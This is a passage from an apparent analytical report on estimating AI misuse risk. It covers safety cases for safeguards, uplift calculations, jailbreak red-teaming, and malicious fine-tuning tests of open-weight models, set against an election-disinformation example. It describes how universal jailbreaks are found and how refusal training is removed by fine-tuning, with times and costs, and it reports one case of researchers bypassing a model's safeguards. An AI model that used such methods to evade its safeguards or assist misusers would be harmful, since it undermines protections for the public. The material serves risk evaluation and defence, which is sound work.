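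Models that are only months apart can differ greatly in ability. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June 2026 that progress in open-weight models had overtaken the debate about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. On this baseline argument, restricting a model achieves little once people can download its equal. But open-weight models had not yet caught up when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight Kimi K3. It scored 32% on a benchmark of attacks on Chrome's software, according to CAISI, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, as The Decoder reported.

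GLM-5.3 then came much closer, at least in Z.AI's own tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and trailed only those two at exploiting them. Barry's figure of six to seven months describes the same model. A developer who chooses the test can therefore also choose the baseline, so the safety case should specify the test before anyone sees the scores.

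With gaps this short, any claim that an ability is unavailable elsewhere goes out of date within months. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers can download similar abilities. But a developer can also use the gap to justify releasing an open-weight model. A release that is three months behind can always pass a comparison with the best closed model, even if it is the most capable model that anyone can run without supervision.

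Cost can change the comparison even between models of similar ability. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. A propagandist who needs thousands of adequate posts may care more about such a difference in cost than about a few points on a benchmark.

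None of these measurements covers disinformation, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. The gap is probably close to zero for writing three sentences about a queue, because models that people downloaded long ago can do it. Models are more likely to differ in their ability to run forty accounts for six months without supervision. A developer that tests only the writing will find no marginal risk, whichever existing model it chooses as the baseline.

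### A lower limit for open-weight models

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed attempt so far to set limits specifically for open-weight models. It adopts the red and yellow lines of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, including those for persuasion, and discusses how they should change once a developer gives up control of the weights. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

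The framework uses four dimensions. The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including its rules and any oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever might trigger the harm, and the framework sorts possible misusers into tiers by skill and resources. The enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards. Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand the harm and recover from it. A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed societal resilience.

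Tse and colleagues use these dimensions to argue that an open-weight model should cross a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Its developer cannot control the environment in which it runs, and publication makes it available to every kind of misuser at once, so the same ability is more likely to cause harm that nobody intercepts. They also want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do through fine-tuning, whereas a closed model can be judged as its provider runs it.

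They give no figure for how much lower the threshold should be, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. Two careful reviewers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake. If the developer has already measured the model after hostile fine-tuning, the extra margin should cover only the looser environment and the wider range of misusers, to avoid counting the effect of fine-tuning twice. The developer needs to state in the safety case which version of the model the threshold applies to.

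The verdict places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer restricts or stages the release, for instance by giving vetted researchers access first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. While a model stays in this zone, it is in practice closed or partly closed. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out after publication to belong there, only hosting sites, platforms and others can still take measures.

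For the forty complaints, nearly everything depends on resilience, because every current model has the ability and neither the environment nor the range of misusers has any useful limit. Tse and colleagues tie the threshold to the resilience of the society that receives the model, but published weights reach all societies on the same day. A district with a trusted local newspaper and prompt election officials might suffer little harm from the false queue, but another district might have neither. The framework leaves the developer to decide whether the limit should protect the average district or the weakest.

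The framework also reintroduces a moving baseline, because it compares open-weight releases with the best closed models, which keep improving. It prescribes the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed those models, standard evaluation for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. An open-weight model as capable as Claude Fable 5.1 would have matched the best public closed models at the start of September 2026, but by December it would have been three months behind. In time it would qualify for lighter measures without having become less capable. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases compound and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold should move, but they set no limit on the total increase.

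### Whether benefits count

Supporters of open release argue that it reduces some of the risks that critics say it creates. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines, adapt it to their systems and respond to an attack without waiting for a foreign company's permission. Kapoor and colleagues gave an early example of defensive use, in which a language model increased the coverage of a tool that searches open-source software for flaws. Fasano and colleagues think that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly help attackers, but even they accept that the model's abilities can also help defenders.

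Open publication may benefit attackers before it benefits defenders. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave trusted defenders a head start, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Open publication gives both sides the model on the same day. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows why that can favour attackers, who need only one working attack while millions of users wait for an update. Tse and colleagues concede that openness lowers the net risk only if defences spread faster than attackers' abilities.

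Some benefits are unrelated to defence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that most countries cannot train a leading model, so restrictions would leave them dependent on a few foreign companies. He also argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised suppliers. His evidence is mostly about smuggled chips and unauthorised use of chatbots at work. It makes the same effect plausible for model weights but doesn't establish its size.

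Nobody has measured the benefits of open-weight models well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software. It also cautions that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. A developer therefore has to weigh benefits and risks that are both poorly measured, and it usually has a commercial reason to publish the weights.

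A safety case can include a benefit in its risk estimate if the benefit reduces the harm in question. For example, if an open-weight model helps platforms catch fake accounts, fewer voters see the forty complaints. Helping cassava farmers doesn't make an election safer, so that benefit belongs in the separate decision about whether the release is worth its risk. The British nuclear rule offers a way to connect the risk estimate to that decision. Above the upper limit, no benefit can justify the risk. Between the limits, the benefits people would lose if the weights stayed private are among the drawbacks to weigh against a further reduction in risk.

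If a safety case counts a model's defensive benefits against its risks, it should support those benefits with the same standard of evidence as any other claim. A developer who argues that local newspapers will use the model to spot coordinated complaints should be able to name some that do and show that they were using it before election day.

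## Estimating misuse risk while the developer controls access

Once a developer has chosen a baseline and a limit, it must estimate how far its model raises risk above the baseline. For a closed model, the estimate must allow for safeguards that slow misusers down without stopping all of them. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make this estimate for a hypothetical AI assistant. They measure how long the safeguards delay an attacker, then calculate how much harm that delay prevents. Shah and colleagues had left that second step to future research.

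Several of the paper's authors work at AISI, and their safety case follows a five-step process that the institute published in February 2025. Under AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer:

1. states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand;
2. describes the safeguards it plans to use;
3. gathers evidence that they work, with outsiders collecting or checking some of it;
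4. plans regular reassessments;
5. decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and gives its reasons.

The fifth step needs a standard for "good enough", which a list of red-team results does not supply. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers the safety case as one way to set that standard, by tying safeguard measurements to a limit on risk.

### The claims

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase the risk of some class of large-scale harm by more than a threshold, T. The developer might express T as expected deaths or dollars of damage a year. Its tests have already shown that the assistant would give meaningful help to misusers if it had no safeguards, so it cannot use an inability argument. Three sub-claims support the top claim:

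- The assistant can push the risk above T in only one way, by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
- As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own policies, the risk from that pathway stays below T.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is in service.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Clymer and colleagues do not name the harm, so that others can adapt the case, although some of their evidence refers to pathogens.

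Most of the paper supports the sub-claim about the chosen pathway. The only evidence that there are no other pathways is experts' reading of the capability tests, and an unforeseen misuse would make that claim false. If a second pathway exists, or if skilled groups gain more from the assistant than novices do, every later calculation can be correct and still miss most of the risk. A reviewer should ask to see the search for other misuses before checking the calculations.

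### Measuring the time that safeguards cost

Experts on the chosen threat first write a set of harmful requests. The set covers each stage of an attempt, in roughly the proportions a real misuser would need. If there are too many routes to harm to cover, the set uses representative tasks instead. The developer does not show the requests to the people who build the safeguards. If the real requests are too dangerous to show a red team, the developer can substitute safer ones but must justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards equally thoroughly on both sets.

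The hypothetical assistant refuses harmful requests, and separate filters check its inputs and outputs. The developer verifies users' identities, bans repeat offenders, pays people who report ways to bypass the safeguards, and updates the safeguards every 24 hours.

A red team then tries to get useful answers to the requests. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as a version without safeguards would give. For each team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. A curve that rises more slowly means that the safeguards take longer to get past.

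A cautious estimate should overstate the risk, and these curves do so only if the red team is at least as good as the novices it represents. Clymer and colleagues therefore let red team members attempt the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest, and tell them the score of each answer they submit. The developer hires contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the others. It excludes anyone who owns shares in the company, because shareholders gain from a launch.

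Account bans need a separate test because red-team members who kept losing their accounts would spend the exercise opening new ones. The main test therefore leaves their accounts open and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A second team estimates the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

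If the developer updated the defences only once a day during the test, a red-team member who found a general way past the safeguards could collect every answer in an afternoon, even though a novice working in a laboratory might be able to use only three answers a day. The developer therefore updates the defences after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours the team worked. Because that extension is hard to get right, the authors prefer testing that continues for as long as the assistant is in service.

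### Turning time into risk

The uplift model compares the expected damage in a world without the assistant with the damage when people can use it. The same formula gives the risk in each situation:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

- *R* is the expected damage per year.
- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.
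- *D* is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- *t* is the time that someone invests in an attempt.
- *f*(*t*) describes how common each length of attempt is.
- *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds.

The integral runs from zero to infinity and averages the chance of success over the time people invest. Only *p* differs between situations. Call it *p*ₙ with no assistant, *p*ᵤ with an unguarded assistant and *p*ₛ with a safeguarded one, and label the risks in the same way. The uplift from the safeguarded assistant is then:

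*U* = *R*ₛ − *R*ₙ

Experts estimate *a*, *D*, *f* and *p*ₙ from their knowledge of the threat, and *p*ᵤ with the help of capability tests. The red team's results give *p*ₛ, through this equation:

*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ᵤ(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests the person has had answered, and *Q* is the number they would make per month without safeguards, so *r*/*Q* is how many months the work would take without safeguards. *E*(*r*) is the extra time they spend getting past safeguards to have *r* requests answered. The equation means that safeguards delay a person's progress but don't change their chance of success once a given number of requests has been answered. If 60 requests take two months without safeguards, and getting past safeguards adds another two, the person has the same chance of success after four months with safeguards as after two months without them.

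The paper prints the unguarded curve, *p*ᵤ, in the formula for the world without the assistant. This looks like a misprint, because the paper defines *p*ₙ for that situation. With the figures in the example below, the printed formula would give an uplift of minus $5.2 million, incorrectly suggesting that releasing the assistant made the world safer.

### A worked example

Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, each success does $10 million of damage, and the safeguards double the time everything takes. These figures are all invented.

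| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success with no model | Success with unguarded model | Success with safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| **Expected damage a year** | | $1.3 million | $8.6 million | $3.4 million |
| **Uplift** | | | $7.3 million | $2.1 million |

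For the unguarded model, the average chance of success is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.86%. Multiplying by 100 attempts gives 0.86 successes a year. In the last column, someone who spends twelve months makes only as much progress as they would have made in six months with an unguarded model, so their chance of success is 2.5%.

The safeguards cut the uplift by 71%, from $7.3 million to $2.1 million. Whether that is enough depends on the value of T and on whether T limits the total risk or the increase in risk. Clymer and colleagues word their top claim both as the risk the assistant poses and as the increase in risk. With T at $3 million, the example passes if T limits the increase of $2.1 million and fails if it limits the total of $3.4 million.

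The percentage is easier to defend than the dollar figures. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every column equally, so they cancel out of the 71%. A developer with only a vague idea of either can still estimate what share of the uplift its safeguards remove, but it can't tell whether the remainder is below T.

The result also depends on whether the safeguards delay attackers on every request or only once. Doubling the time assumes that they slow every request. If they instead delay each attacker only once, by half a month at the start, linear interpolation between the known points on the unguarded curve gives about 0.71 successes a year and an uplift of $5.8 million. Attackers who invest one month still fail, but the delay barely affects those who invest twelve.

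Real safeguards may be closer to the one-off case. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. For two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, an expert needed 10 minutes for the older and more than seven hours for the newer. Despite this large improvement, a novice who took ten times as long as the expert would spend only about 70 hours on the newer system, close to the half month in the example. AISI expects novices to take far longer than its experts but doesn't give a figure. Bans and daily updates matter so much in the safety case because they force an attacker to repeat this effort.

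A developer that puts only the average time into the formula can also understate the risk. The paper treats *E*(*r*) as a random quantity because some people get past safeguards sooner than others. Suppose half the novices find a ready-made jailbreak and lose no time, while the other half take three times as long as they would without safeguards. The average time still doubles, but expected successes rise from 0.34 to about 0.52 because the safeguards don't slow the first half at all.

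At the other extreme, safeguards that multiplied the time by ten would push *p*ₛ below *p*ₙ, and the formula would give a negative uplift. But people would stop using an assistant that slowed them down so much, so the developer should use whichever of the two curves is higher at each point.

Publishing the weights sets *E*(*r*) to roughly zero. The equation for the safeguarded model then reduces to *p*ₛ = *p*ᵤ, and expected successes return to 0.86 a year. The uplift returns to $7.3 million, which erases the whole $5.2 million reduction even though the model and its refusal training are unchanged. Someone has to spend time removing the refusals, but once one person has done so and republished the modified copy, everyone else only has to download it.

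### When safeguards fail after release

After release, many more people look for jailbreaks than took part in the red team's test, and one who has no wish to cause harm may still publish a method that others use. The second sub-claim therefore depends on three policies:

1. The developer tests the assistant before release, and releases it only if the estimated risk is below T.
2. Testing continues while the assistant is in service. The red team can spend months on it, and can use any jailbreak that novices could find or buy.
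3. If the tests predict that risk will exceed T, the developer corrects the problem within one month by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

The one-month period is arbitrary and stands in for however long a real developer would need. A simulation of a sudden failure tests whether one month is short enough. In it, attempts start at random dates, and a universal jailbreak becomes public on a chosen day, after which the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate.

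In the worked example, someone who has worked against the safeguards for six months has made as much progress as they would have made in three months without them, which gives a 1% chance of success. If the safeguards fail that day, another month of work raises the chance to about 1.5%, compared with 1.25% if they had held. (As printed, the paper's pseudo-code appears to count the earlier progress twice, which would give 2.5% instead of 1.5%.) Risk therefore climbs gradually as thousands of these small gains accumulate. In the paper's simulation, risk took three months to pass T, so a developer that responded within one month would have acted in time.

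This margin exists because the harm takes months to bring about. It also depends on the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. A widely reported jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and three months would then be too optimistic. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow for harms that a jailbreak would make possible within days, and they leave that problem to future work.

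Anthropic had to respond much faster in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

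The suspension shows that the operator of a closed model can withdraw it immediately and repair a safeguard within a month. It is weaker evidence for the third policy as written, because a government order prompted the response and no estimate had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. If so, the uplift from the jailbreak was close to zero, and the model in the safety case would not have led to a suspension.

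### Six assumptions, and where disinformation breaks them

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can make each one conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. They had slow, technical harms in mind, and disinformation clearly violates three of the six assumptions.

| Assumption | Does it hold for disinformation? |
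|---|---|
| 1. An attempt succeeds only if someone spends at least two weeks on it. | **No.** Harm can follow within hours. |
| 2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly. | Doubtful. Campaigns cluster around elections. |
| 3. Attempts are independent of each other. | **No.** Campaigns copy each other's stories and reach the same readers. |
| 4. The model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. | **No.** Time is not the main cost. |
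| 5. People make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model. | Doubtful. Many different requests produce equally useful text. |
| 6. People make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more. | Doubtful. Some campaigns depend on volume. |

The response period depends on the two-week minimum, which is easy to leave out of the formula. If the contractor posts the forty complaints about the polling-station queue on election morning, the harm is done by the time the polls close, and a developer that fixes its filter by the end of the month protects only the next election. The authors also consider their case hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and a single request might be enough to produce all forty complaints.

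The average number of successes is the same whether or not attempts are independent, as long as the probability of success for each attempt is correct. But one campaign's false story can make the next more believable, or readers may have tired of it by then, so neither *p* nor *D* is a fixed number that experts could estimate for a single campaign.

The assumption about time is the most serious problem, because safeguards on writing hardly affect the work of keeping accounts open and finding readers. The formula also uses the same *a* with and without the model. If cheap text led twice as many people to try, and each person's chance of success stayed the same, the risk would double but the formula would show no uplift. A developer could fix this by estimating *a* and *D* separately for each situation, which is necessary for disinformation anyway.

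The authors call their uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", even for the harms it suits. They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but advise caution wherever the conclusion depends on its details. Conservative inputs only partly solve the problem, because the margins multiply. In the worked example, doubling both the number of attempts and the damage per success raises the estimated uplift with safeguards from $2.1 million to $8.4 million, which is more than the original estimate for the AI model without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations like this would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

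### What developers and testers have done since

Some of the testing that the safety case calls for is now common. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and committed to running these searches continuously while the model is in service. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, works on a fix and tests again. This resembles the second policy, but computing hours measure the defender's effort rather than the attacker's, which the uplift model requires.

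Refusal rates don't measure how long a novice would need to keep trying to get past a model's refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The best models in that test refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. The novice in the safety case has up to $30,000, so that estimate does not show that a jailbreak would exceed the novice's budget. The estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort and uses FAR.AI's own software, and FAR.AI expects a skilled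 person to find many more ways past the safeguards.

Protection also varies with the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works at AISI and co-authored the safety case, said that defeating safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI suggests that misuse is easier to block when the same requests have few harmless uses, so disinformation would probably be harder to block. The time measured for pathogens therefore can't be used as an estimate for election propaganda.

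Fixes also need testing. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. A developer in that position knows it responded within the month but has no independent evidence that the risk fell again.

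The policies also depend on developers hearing about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that many developers have no official channel for such reports, and that most programmes impose broad confidentiality agreements. Developers also grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, usually by unpublished rules. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the developer of Grok and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and has an interest in more outside testing, but the claim about missing channels is easy to check.

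After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic and several partners drafted a public scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. These scores are a rough substitute for the inputs to the uplift model. The gain over existing tools corresponds to the gap between *p*ᵤ and *p*ₙ, and the other scores relate to *E*(*r*). A developer can assign the scores in hours, whereas a full estimate might take weeks, but the total can't be compared with T because it isn't in the same units.

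Other researchers have made the risk estimate more detailed. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* divides cyber risk into representative scenarios. For each, it models how often someone starts an attack, how likely the attack is to succeed and how much harm would follow, with experts estimating the effect of AI. The result is a claim such as an X% probability of more than $Y of damage in a year, which an average can't convey. In the worked example, if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 12% without the model and 29% with the safeguarded model. A board may find these percentages easier to judge than $2.1 million.

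The uplift model also has no term for the harm of blocking legitimate users. *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the new filter flags harmless coding requests more often. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), which tested biology assistants, allowed safeguards to block at most 20% of harmless requests. For two setups built on an Opus model, it could not rule out rates as high as 52% and 41%. The model provider's own blocking accounted for nearly all of those setups' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the researchers' added controls contributed nothing. A company that builds a product on someone else's model should therefore test the complete product, or it may attribute the provider's blocking to its own filter.

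Pressure from blocked users also matters for the sub-claim that safeguards stay in place. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a change that cut biology queries passed to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic presented the change as a reduction in false alarms, which need not make the filter weaker. But the earlier red-team curves were measured on the old filter, so a developer that makes such a change has to repeat the red-team test before relying on the same risk estimate.

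## Testing an open-weight model as an attacker could modify it

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of written questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer them. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above the company's estimate for human experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports both results. A developer who cited only the first score would have described the released model correctly but misled readers about what people could do with it.

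Once the weights are public, there is no single version to test. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a model A that passes its evaluation and a series of modified copies, A₁ to Aₙ, that would have failed it. Nobody tests the copies before people use them, and each generation can differ more from the model that passed. The paper cites experiments in which a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing removed a model's safety training.

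A developer therefore needs to estimate the most harmful ability someone could get from the weights. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, the developer retrains its own model for harm before release and measures what it can then do. Tse and colleagues consider such a test a necessary step before an open release, and say it gives a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could extract. That bound holds only for attackers no better equipped than the testers, because someone with more money, better data or later tools may get more out of the same weights.

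### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own best training methods. They covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three risks that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks. They left out the third, AI systems that improve themselves, because the model was far from the company's threshold and a little more training was unlikely to get it there.

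They modified one copy of the model only so that it would stop refusing requests. This copy refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They specialised other copies in either biology, with access to a web browser, or hacking, with access to a browser and a command line.

The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). For biology, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model through jailbreaks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

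| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting procedures that are not online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

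In four further tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned copies did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Hostile training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The team trained a copy on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and then tested it on harder ones. Its score rose by no more than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints.

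Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The other open-weight models had not been trained for misuse, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The comparison also can't show that the total risk was acceptable, and Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider total as well as added risk.

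METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. In response to the review, for example, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and ran all the models again. The correction was important because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests in which o3 had not already beaten the expert level. The finding that o3 was below "High" may therefore have depended heavily on this one test, and so may much of the reassurance from gpt-oss scoring below o3.

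METR also asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the thresholds. The review was also limited because OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

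The scores are now out of date. In 2025, none of the tested models could get through a simulated network without hints. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Amazon (2026) found that its open-weight model Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, closed models far newer than o3, on a private set of work tasks. If a developer showed today that its model scored below o3, that would show almost nothing about present risk, but the developer could still copy the design of the test.

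### What the test left out, and what others have done since

OpenAI did not test persuasion or disinformation, because the test covered only categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework and it had stopped tracking persuasion four months earlier. The study therefore does not show what a version of gpt-oss modified for misuse could do for the contractor with the forty accounts.

A worst-case test for disinformation would need to train and test the model on a task other than writing. For example, testers could train a copy to run forty believable accounts for six months and measure how well it does.

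Few developers of open-weight models have published anything comparable, even for biology. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a hostile fine-tuning test before release. They warn that without common tests, developers may miss dangerous abilities or add safeguards that only look good in an evaluation.

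A wider survey reached a similar result. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, do not account for the distinct risks of open weights, and they propose "proportional evaluation" to do so. They reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met their criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none. Casper is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent. Developers may also run tests that they never publish, but a reviewer can't give credit for a test that nobody has described.

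Z.AI helped write the framework that describes these tests as necessary. A reviewer of its staged release of GLM-5.3 would want to know whether the vetted partners examined the model as Z.AI had trained it or a copy retrained for harm. If they examined only the original, the staged release gave them time to study the model, but they did not measure the worst harm a modified copy could do.

### Choosing which attacker to imitate

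Developers have to imagine an attacker for a worst-case test because they can't spend unlimited money attacking their own models. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. The last column of the table below applies these tiers to the polling-station campaign.

| Actor | Means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools | The contractor |
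| Skilled developers | Fine-tune on a single machine with public software | A freelancer who adapts the model to the local dialect |
| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build software agents around it | A firm that automates the forty accounts |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's | An intelligence agency |

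The attacker OpenAI imagined falls somewhere between the last two tiers. METR pointed out that this choice omits the case of a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate research and then publishes the improved weights. The start-up would intend no harm, but it would have given everyone a more dangerous model.

Testing each tier separately, with a small budget for ordinary users and a large one for agencies, overlooks the fact that ordinary users can download copies that a professional team has stripped of safeguards. A user's own skill limits what he can do to the weights, but not the quality of the copy he starts from. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

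Some people who make a dangerous copy of a model will keep it to themselves. An intelligence agency that has spent a million dollars on a copy for its own campaigns has good reason to keep it secret, while a hobbyist may publish one for the attention. The developer should therefore estimate how capable a modified copy anyone could make, to assess harms that a single capable group could cause. It also needs to estimate how capable a copy is likely to circulate, to assess harms that depend on many people taking part. Disinformation requires both estimates, because a state can run a large campaign alone and a thousand small contractors can each run a small one.

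Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This requirement limits misuse less if someone rents out access to a modified copy, because the customers need neither the hardware nor the skill.

The budget matters because attacks vary so much in cost. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack that needs thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, whereas OpenAI assumed a budget of at least $1 million. A single score at the highest budget doesn't show how much of that ability an attacker could get cheaply. If a copy modified by an attacker completed 45% of a set of harmful tasks after $100 of training and 50% after $1 million, nearly anyone could produce most of the danger. If the figures were 10% and 50%, the risk would depend mainly on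 whether a rich actor chose to publish the modified model. If developers report results at several budgets, reviewers can tell these situations apart.

Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the hardest hacking puzzles. A well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't. The contractor can throw away failed drafts with almost no consequence, but if the platform catches one of his accounts, it may find the other thirty-nine. Testers should therefore use the threat model to set a separate limit for each step of the attack.

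### The safety gap

Testing a model both with and without its safeguards shows how much of its apparent safety depends on them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous ability between a model without its safeguards and the same model with them. Ideally, testers would ask truly dangerous questions and have experts grade the answers, but publishing such a test would itself be risky. The toolkit instead combines two measurements:

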